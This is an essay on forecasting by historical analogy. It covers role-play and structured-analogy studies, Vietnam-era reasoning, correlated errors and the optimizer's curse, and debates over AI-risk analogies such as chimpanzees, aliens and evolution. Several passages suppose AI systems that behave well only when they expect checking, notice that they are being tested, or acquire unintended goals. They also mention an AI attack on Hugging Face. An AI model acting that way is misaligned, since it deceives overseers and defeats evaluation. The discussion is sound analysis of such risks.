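In Green's study, university students each took the role of one party to a conflict and negotiated with students playing the others. Their decision became the forecast. Of 105 forecasts made this way, 62% were correct. Other students, who read the same descriptions and gave their opinion, were right 31% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people's best choices depend on what others choose, were also right 31% of the time.

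Few people would have predicted this result. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, managers and police educators, how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50% for the game theorists and 40% for role-play.

Role-play probably helps because the result of a negotiation depends on how each side reacts to the other, which is hard for one person to imagine. The students experienced those reactions directly, such as when someone playing the other side refused their offer. An analogy provides this information only if the people in the old case reacted as those in the new one will.

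The comparison is imperfect because the role-players were students, the people using structured analogies were experts, and Green collected the two sets of forecasts in different studies. The researchers testing these methods also recommend them. Armstrong says in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the design of Green's first study favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger than it appeared. That may be right, but Armstrong later worked with Green and was not a neutral judge.

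Later tests also found that structured analogies improve forecasts. In 2015 Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues reported that the method was 8.4% more accurate on average than unaided judgement at forecasting the effects of unusual events. Having experts discuss their forecasts in a group raised accuracy by 54.4%. Green and Armstrong, by contrast, had found that experts who consulted others did no better than those who worked alone. In 2022 a team that included Nikolopoulos asked 69 people with some expertise to forecast whether very large projects would meet their goals. A simplified version of the method was again more accurate than unaided judgement, and group discussion improved the results further. Listing analogies therefore seems to help, although by varying amounts, and talking to other people may help more.

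### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments seldom use anything as orderly as Green and Armstrong's procedure. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how American leaders reasoned in 1965, when President Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and found that three analogies mattered most:

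- At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a larger war followed. American officials concluded that they had to resist aggression early.
- In Korea in 1950, American troops saved the South from a communist invasion. But when they advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war.
- At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated a French garrison, and France gave up the war. This suggested that America might lose too.

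Khong argues that analogies helped officials work out what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which options would work, rather than just justifying decisions they had already made. His best evidence is the form the intervention in Vietnam took. Munich would have justified almost any use of force, including an invasion of North Vietnam. The Korean analogy explains why Johnson and his advisers chose to fight but increased the bombing gradually and kept ground troops out of North Vietnam. They wanted to repeat the rescue of South Korea without provoking China again.

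Some officials saw the problem with this comparison at the time. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that America had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an open invasion. South Vietnam had an unstable government and was fighting a rebellion. Success in Korea therefore didn't show that intervention would succeed in Vietnam, because driving back an invading army would not create a government that people were willing to defend.

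Ball preferred the French analogy. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, replied in a 1965 memo that France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war, whereas America was not a colonial power and was less divided at home. These differences were real but mattered less than Bundy thought, and American opinion later turned against the war too. Officials seem to have examined the unwelcome analogy more critically than the one that supported their plans.

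Khong uses psychology to explain why capable people reason this way. One problem is that people tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface. Korea and Vietnam were both divided Asian countries with a communist North, so people who had lived through the Korean War would think of it during the Vietnam War.

In experiments, people often miss a useful analogy between different subjects until they are told to look for it. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also kill healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found it unaided. About 30% found it after reading a story about a general who divided his army among several roads to attack a fortress, and about 75% did when told that the story might help.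 Later researchers have disputed how far this result applies to people outside the laboratory, who know more about the cases they compare.

### Neustadt and May's method

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt wanted officials to slow down before acting on an analogy. According to War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight*, in the method from their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, officials first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. When someone suggests an analogy, they list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it, and May wanted at least three of each.

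Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) adds a third column for what each similarity or difference implies, and recommends comparing several cases, even when a situation is radically new. Without the extra column, officials could easily list three differences that don't affect the conclusion. Ball's memo on Korea would have passed this test but still failed to change the policy, so a good list isn't enough if the people in charge have already made up their minds.

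Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a decision. They called this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked during the swine flu scare of 1976 what would persuade officials to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone at once. Nobody answered him properly, and the mass vaccination went ahead. Someone who wants an AI treaty modelled on nuclear arms control could ask what would make them give up the comparison. A reasonable answer would be that inspection methods repeatedly failed, in tests, to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

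### Why famous failures can't show how often analogies help

Neustadt and May supported their method mainly with stories of decisions, many of which went badly. Jeffrey Record, who studied the influence of Munich and Vietnam on American foreign policy, also aimed to examine the "downside of over-reliance" on reasoning by historical analogy. These histories show how an analogy can mislead a government, but they don't establish how often that happens.

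Analogies are so common that a historian will find one behind almost any decision. Green and Armstrong cite a study which found that a third of the testimony at a Senate hearing on America's first development aid programme relied on them. If officials cite Munich before most wars, they will have cited it before most disastrous wars, whether or not citing it makes disaster more likely. To find out whether analogies make decisions worse, researchers would need to compare decisions that relied on them with similar decisions that did not.

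Analogies have also contributed to decisions that most people now praise, which a collection of failures would leave out. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison made some advisers less willing to support a strike. President Kennedy chose a blockade, and the crisis ended without a war. The outcome doesn't prove that Pearl Harbor was a good analogy, since a surprise strike might have been a mistake for other reasons, such as the risk of Soviet retaliation.

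A good result doesn't prove that the reasoning was good. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman compared it to the aggression of Germany, Italy and Japan before the Second World War. The New York Review of Books notes that Neustadt and May support his initial decision to send troops but criticise the analogies behind it. Historians who judged analogies only by their results would have to rate Truman's highly after the rescue of South Korea, and then perhaps lower their rating after China intervened a few months later.

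### Can a metaphor change what people want governments to do?

An analogy can also affect policy by changing how voters feel about a problem, even if nobody uses it to make a forecast. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how an imaginary city called Addison should reduce crime. Everyone read the same statistics, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. More than 70% of those who read about a beast proposed stronger enforcement, such as more police, compared with about 55% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted social reforms. Most people said the statistics had persuaded them, and hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them.

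Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four similar experiments, adding a version of the text with no metaphor and asking people for their views before they read it. Reading about the city's crime raised support for enforcement, but the metaphors made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that found the effect again, and argued that public opinion on crime had changed in the meantime. A single metaphor seems to shift opinions a little sometimes, but not reliably enough to assume that it will do so on another subject.

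Research on metaphors for AI has mostly measured people's attitudes to using it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". People compared AI to tools, brains, gods and thieves, among other things, and those who chose "thief" trusted it less. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI.

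This doesn't show that the metaphor caused the distrust. An illustrator who believes that AI companies have copied her work may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. To test whether the metaphor itself causes distrust, researchers have to assign metaphors to participants at random.

In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues told 260 people that a chatbot was like a toddler, a trained professional or something in between, while a hidden person typed all the replies. People liked the chatbot more when the metaphor had led them to expect less of it. Metaphors can therefore change how people judge the same AI product, but the experiment didn't measure support for stricter laws. Researchers could adapt it fairly easily by describing the same AI policy to different people as part of an arms race, a safety programme or an industrial strategy.

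A comparison can strongly affect a court case without changing anyone's feelings. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives an example from Maas about Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's maker will probably be protected if courts treat the chatbot like a search engine, but may be liable for what the chatbot writes if they treat it as a creator of content. Judges have to choose one category or the other, so the comparison they accept largely decides the case.

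### Which AI questions can people forecast this way?

The conflicts Green and Armstrong studied had a few parties, a short list of possible outcomes and many precedents. Some questions about AI policy are similar, such as whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, or whether AI companies would share reports of near misses. Structured analogies might improve forecasts on these questions. Whether a superintelligent system would try to escape human control is a very different question, and the experiments give little support for answering it by analogy.

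Even for political questions, one analogy is probably not enough. A researcher who predicts that AI talks will fail because the Baruch Plan failed is like the experts who were right 38% of the time. It would be better to ask several people who have negotiated different kinds of agreement, such as arms treaties, trade deals and rules for chemical plants. Each would list and rate the cases they know before hearing from the others. Few AI researchers have negotiated such agreements, so people who want good forecasts would have to look outside the field.

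Role-play may be even more useful for proposals that depend on how a rival reacts. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to deter a country from building superintelligence alone. Teams playing the American and Chinese governments could test whether the threatened side backs down, hides its work or retaliates. Many repetitions with different players would be more informative than one elaborate exercise, since Green's students still reached the wrong result 38% of the time. An advanced AI system would be much harder to include as a player, because whoever played it would bring human motives and limits, and people disagree about what motives and limits such a system would have.

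The low accuracy of all these methods matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose officials think talks on AI will probably fail because earlier talks on nuclear weapons did. Holding talks risks little, so a forecast that is wrong about half the time is a poor reason not to hold them. If officials wanted to attack a rival's data centre because they thought waiting would repeat the mistake of appeasing Hitler at Munich, they would need much stronger evidence, since an error could start a war between nuclear powers.

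Hatz argues that researchers should keep examining the nuclear analogy because policymakers already use it. Based on the experiments, one practical way to do this is to ask officials who cite nuclear history for two more cases before they make a prediction. Officials who can't think of any would at least learn that they are relying on one example.

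## When do analogies compound error?

More analogies don't always provide more information, although experts who could think of several similar cases did better in Green and Armstrong's experiment. Five analogies that share a mistake can make people much more confident while leaving them hardly any better informed. A single analogy can also mislead people if its conclusion depends on too many things matching or if they chose it for the answer it gives. Simple calculations with invented numbers show how large these errors can get.

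### When everything has to match

Inspectors have kept track of nuclear material at declared sites. This is evidence that they could enforce an AI treaty only if the two cases match in at least five ways. Chips must be as hard to make in secret as weapons material. Inspectors must be able to find existing chips and tell permitted training from forbidden training. The treaty's limit on training must remain meaningful as training methods improve, and inspectors must discover violations early enough for other governments to respond.

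For example, if each of these has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who checks them one at a time will find each likely and may not notice that the conclusion is unlikely.

| Chance that each one holds | All of 3 hold | All of 5 hold | All of 10 hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
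| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The chance that all five hold is higher if they tend to hold together. For example, a sensor that could recognise forbidden training would also help inspectors discover it early. If all five always held or failed together, the chance would be 80%.

Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic, because almost any conclusion looks improbable when split into ten steps. A conclusion can also be true even if the analogy for it fails. If inspections still had a 20% chance of working when the analogy failed, for example because of a steady supply of informers, their overall chance of working would be 33% plus 20% of the remaining 67%, or about 46%.

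### Errors that several analogies share

Averaging several estimates usually helps because some are too high and others too low. It helps less when they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of n analogies gives an estimate whose error has variance v (roughly, the average squared error), and the errors of any two have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of:

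v[r + (1 − r)/n]

With five analogies and unrelated errors, this is 0.2v, compared with v for a single analogy. With r = 0.6, it is 0.68v. Adding analogies shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand would leave about 0.6v.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which applies this formula to panels of AI judges, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's work in 1965. It also converts the result into an equivalent number of independent estimates, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Five analogies with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI judges, whose agreement can look like much stronger evidence than it is. In decision analysis, Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) found that the loss of precision from dependent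 sources can be "remarkably large".

Averaging analogies does not reduce a bias they all share. If five analogies each overstate a risk by ten percentage points, so does their average. For example, electricity, aircraft and reactors could not plan. If the ability to plan makes a technology harder to control, all three analogies make AI look easier to control than it is. Adding the telegraph would not correct this, because it could not plan either.

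Analogies from one writer are especially likely to share errors, because the same assumptions brought them to mind. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's. Averaging one person's estimates helps more if the person starts again from a different premise. The paper also cites evidence that people's estimates can converge under social influence without becoming more accurate, so people have good reason to write down their own analogies before discussing them. Asking several chatbots for analogies is a poor substitute, because different language models also make correlated errors, especially the more capable ones.

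### Counting one similarity three times

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the textbook guideline that several analogies for the same conclusion make an argument stronger. But each analogy strengthens the argument only to the extent that it adds something new.

A claim with a 1% chance of being true, for example, has odds of 1 to 99. If three independent analogies each triple the odds, they become 27 to 99, a probability of about 21%. If all three analogies rest on the same similarity, the odds should triple only once, to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

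People who worry about AI sometimes compare training it to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be gentle when young and dangerous as an adult. Adding a bear cub would hardly strengthen the argument, because anyone who doubts that an AI system resembles a young wild animal will doubt all three comparisons for the same reason.

### Picking the most convenient analogy

Suppose the true risk is 10%, and five analogies give independent, unbiased estimates of it, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Someone who reports only the highest estimate will report about 16% on average, because selecting the highest introduces an upward bias.

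Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the choice may still be the best available, but its estimate will usually be too optimistic. The name seems to come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, whose results Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The average overstatement is 0.56 standard deviations for a choice between two estimates, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

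These figures assume that the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their other figures, but confirmed that the overstatement shrinks as the true values move further apart. It also shrinks when the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the overstatement from picking the highest of five estimates falls to about 0.7 standard deviations, because picking the highest selects only on the part of the error that differs between estimates and leaves the part that all five share.

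Selection can bias a debate even when everyone is honest. If five people each publish one comparison and readers repeat the most frightening one, the public debate will be as biased as if one person had chosen it. People who want less regulation may instead spread the reassuring comparison. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so someone could support almost any view by quoting only one of them.

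### Barnett's charge against AI-risk writers

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accused people who warn about AI of choosing analogies selectively. His ten examples included comparisons of AI to an engineered virus, an octopus, a corporation and an actress playing a part. He thought such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, yet leave people feeling that they have a model of it.

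One analogy Barnett criticized was the comparison of AI to a chimpanzee, which Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had repeated on a podcast. He asked why she had not compared AI to a golden retriever. He agreed that chimpanzees show that a creature raised kindly could still turn on its owner, but he saw no reason to think they are a better guide than dogs to how likely AI is to do so.

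One reader replied that dogs are the stranger choice, because people have domesticated very few species and each took a long time. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it in training. Both differences are real, but which matters more depends on why dogs are safe. Breeders kept the animals that behaved well, and a wolf could not have worked out what the breeder wanted and pretended to be tame. Training might produce a reliable character in an AI system in the same way, or it might only make the system behave well when it expects someone to check. More animal comparisons would not settle which of these happens.

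Barnett also objected to comparisons with aliens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had written that building superior AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Barnett pointed out that nobody has met an alien, and that the word suggests creatures that share no history or concepts with us and are often bent on extermination. AI systems, by contrast, learn from human writing, and developers shape them for human purposes.

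Some readers defended the alien comparison because, they said, it only expresses ignorance. An alien might be friendly, hostile or indifferent, so they thought the comparison was less likely to cause overconfidence than one with today's chatbots. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it rules out most of what people use the comparison for. If "alien" means only that we can't predict what AI will do, the comparison is not evidence that AI will be hostile.

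### Is the charge fair?

Barnett's ten examples show that alarming analogies are common, but they don't show that the writers considered other analogies and rejected them. He also said he got more criticism for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he would expect for comparing it to aliens, at least on forums where many readers worry about AI. He admitted this rested on unreliable memory. A better test would collect every comparison in a sample of articles, including the reassuring ones, and have people who didn't know the writers' views rate how well each fits. Maas's catalogue of 55 analogies would be a useful list of alternatives.

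Sceptics of AI risk choose their comparisons too. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has compared AI to ballpoint pens. Barnett described future AI systems as "born directly into our society" and providing friendship to millions. A reader complained that this made them sound like children, and so made it seem natural that they would grow up well. Barnett replied that he had clearly marked the passage as a picture of what he expected and not as an argument, a defence that many of the writers he criticised could also make.

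Several readers also thought he was asking for the impossible, since people can't reason about a system that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something. Extrapolating from present AI systems is also a comparison, with those systems as the source case. Barnett's position was more moderate than some of these replies suggest. He accepted analogies as explanations, and as evidence when someone has looked systematically for all the relevant cases. He objected to people who offer a vivid example as though they had done that search.

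### What human evolution might show about AI goals

The analogy with human evolution is more serious than the ones with animals and aliens because it proposes a mechanism. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want love, pleasure and tasty food, and who often use contraception. Training similarly favours AI systems that score well on whatever their developers measure, so the systems may also end up with goals their developers did not intend.

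*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains why this could happen. Training adjusts a model until its outputs on the training data score well on the developers' measure. A model that has to handle many different situations may search for good answers itself, guided by its own objective. That objective has to agree with the developers' measure only on the training data. Similarly, a program that learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which all the dogs were white might call any white animal a dog. Our taste for sugar helped our ancestors find scarce food, but now it makes many of us overweight.

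*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* uses a thought experiment to argue that people don't share natural selection's supposed goal. Hardly anyone would accept an offer to be killed and replaced with something that uses their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, so spreading our genes can't be what we most want.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that most people do want there to be future people like themselves, which is roughly what passing on genes amounts to. It also suggests that people with a much stronger drive to reproduce might never have built the industrial civilisation that now supports billions of us, though this is hard to test. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford to raise, but the human population is enormous. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard, and *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes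 a dispute over what it should be. An AI developer, by contrast, would at least know what the system was supposed to do.

### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison matches the wrong things. It would need to show a system trained in one environment and the same system then misbehaving in another. But each person alive today started with a new brain and learned in the modern world. Pope therefore sees ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, which would be expected to produce different behavior.

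Natural selection also had much less control over what people learn than developers have over an AI system. It changed the genes that guide a brain's growth, and then each brain learned for a lifetime. Pope estimates that, at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Developers usually train AI by directly adjusting the numbers that determine what a model does, which is more like changing the connections in an adult's brain than choosing the adult's genes.

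Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison. The brain's reward system encourages some behaviour and discourages the rest, and people develop values as they grow up. This matches AI training more closely, but it isn't obviously reassuring. A child praised for sharing may become a generous adult, or one who shares only when people are watching. Children are also born with social instincts that may make them easier to bring up well, and AI systems may have nothing equivalent.

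Pope illustrates his objection with a car company run by insane clowns, whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions. Pope is right that a failure in one case is not evidence about another case where the cause is absent.

His argument is weakest on whether he has identified the only cause. Someone can accept everything he says about genes and brains and still hold that good results in training don't reveal how a system achieves them, or what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. That claim doesn't rely on evolution, so rejecting the analogy doesn't refute it. It also applies to the program that mistakes white cats for dogs, even though that program had no genes and only one training run.

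Some writers use evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that natural selection had no constant target, because the traits that helped people reproduce changed with their surroundings. Developers can keep selecting for the same behaviour, so on this view AI systems should be more likely to do what people selected them for. One commenter on the post agreed with most of its facts about biology but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy for AI systems acquiring the wrong goals. When people agree on the facts of a source case but draw opposite conclusions from it, those facts alone are little help in judging how probable either conclusion is.

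Evolution is better evidence that such a failure is possible. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. This would refute the claim that training an AI system to behave well must give it good goals. But it doesn't show that the failure is likely, or that the resulting goals would be dangerous.

*The Selfish Machine* criticises a separate argument by Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to act on AI systems themselves and to favour selfish ones. His argument depends on competition among AI systems, so Pope's objection about genes and brains mostly doesn't apply to it. But if developers decide which systems survive, dog breeding may be a closer comparison than evolution in the wild.

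### Four working rules

Listing cases without looking at their outcomes is the remedy for a biased record of expert warnings, and it also makes it harder to choose an analogy because of how it ended. Someone who wants to know how often new technologies escape control should first decide what counts as a technology and what counts as losing control, then take every case that qualifies from an existing catalogue.

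One of Barnett's readers suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between the two. A critic is probably best placed to choose the rival. For example, someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee would have to explain what made dogs different, which is more useful than adding another example of a chimpanzee attack.

Explaining in a sentence what caused the outcome in the source case shows how many things have to match for the analogy to hold. It also exposes double counting, because two analogies with the same causal explanation should count roughly once. If nobody can write that sentence, the analogy may still be a good illustration, but it shouldn't change anyone's estimate by much.

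*Where direct evidence exists, it should replace the analogy.* *The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses war casualties as an example. Knowing that most wars have fewer than a million casualties helps in guessing the toll of the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine that way, because people can examine reports from the war itself. Researchers can now test how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, so they need the evolution analogy much less than they did twenty years ago. For example, the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about the goals of AI systems than people's use of contraception is.

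Tests of today's AI systems provide only indirect evidence about more capable ones, because a future system might notice that it is being tested or developers might train it differently. But present and future systems are likely to have more causes in common than AI systems and early humans do, and researchers can repeat the tests on each new model.

An analogy that has guided people's work can be hard to give up. Some 19th-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of light from hot gases for musical patterns. Quantum mechanics later provided a completely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when researchers collect data to fit it. People who design every AI test to look for betrayal may miss ordinary incompetence, and those who expect a helpful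 tool may not test for betrayal at all.

### Testing a nuclear claim

Someone might argue that the United States and China will accept limits on advanced AI because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear weapons, citing the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the two missile agreements of 1972. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agreement seemed 5% likely before considering these four, and that each one alone would triple the odds. Treating them as independent would raise the probability to 81%. But the same two governments negotiated all four within nine years, and the two missile agreements were parts of one bargain. If together they justify only one tripling, the probability is about 14%. The right figure is probably between the two, and much closer to 14%.

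A list of cases drawn up in advance would also include the Baruch Plan, Eisenhower's rejected proposal for inspection flights and the testing moratorium that collapsed in 1961. The missile agreements should count for less than their fame suggests, because they depended on there being a point beyond which more weapons added little, and AI has no known equivalent. The test ban required less of both sides, so it is better evidence for a modest AI agreement than for a strict one.

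Some of the remaining questions can be investigated directly, without an analogy. Engineers can test on real chips whether inspectors could recognise a forbidden training run that the owner is trying to disguise. Diplomats can ask the Chinese and US governments which incidents each would report through the new warning channel, then see whether they do.
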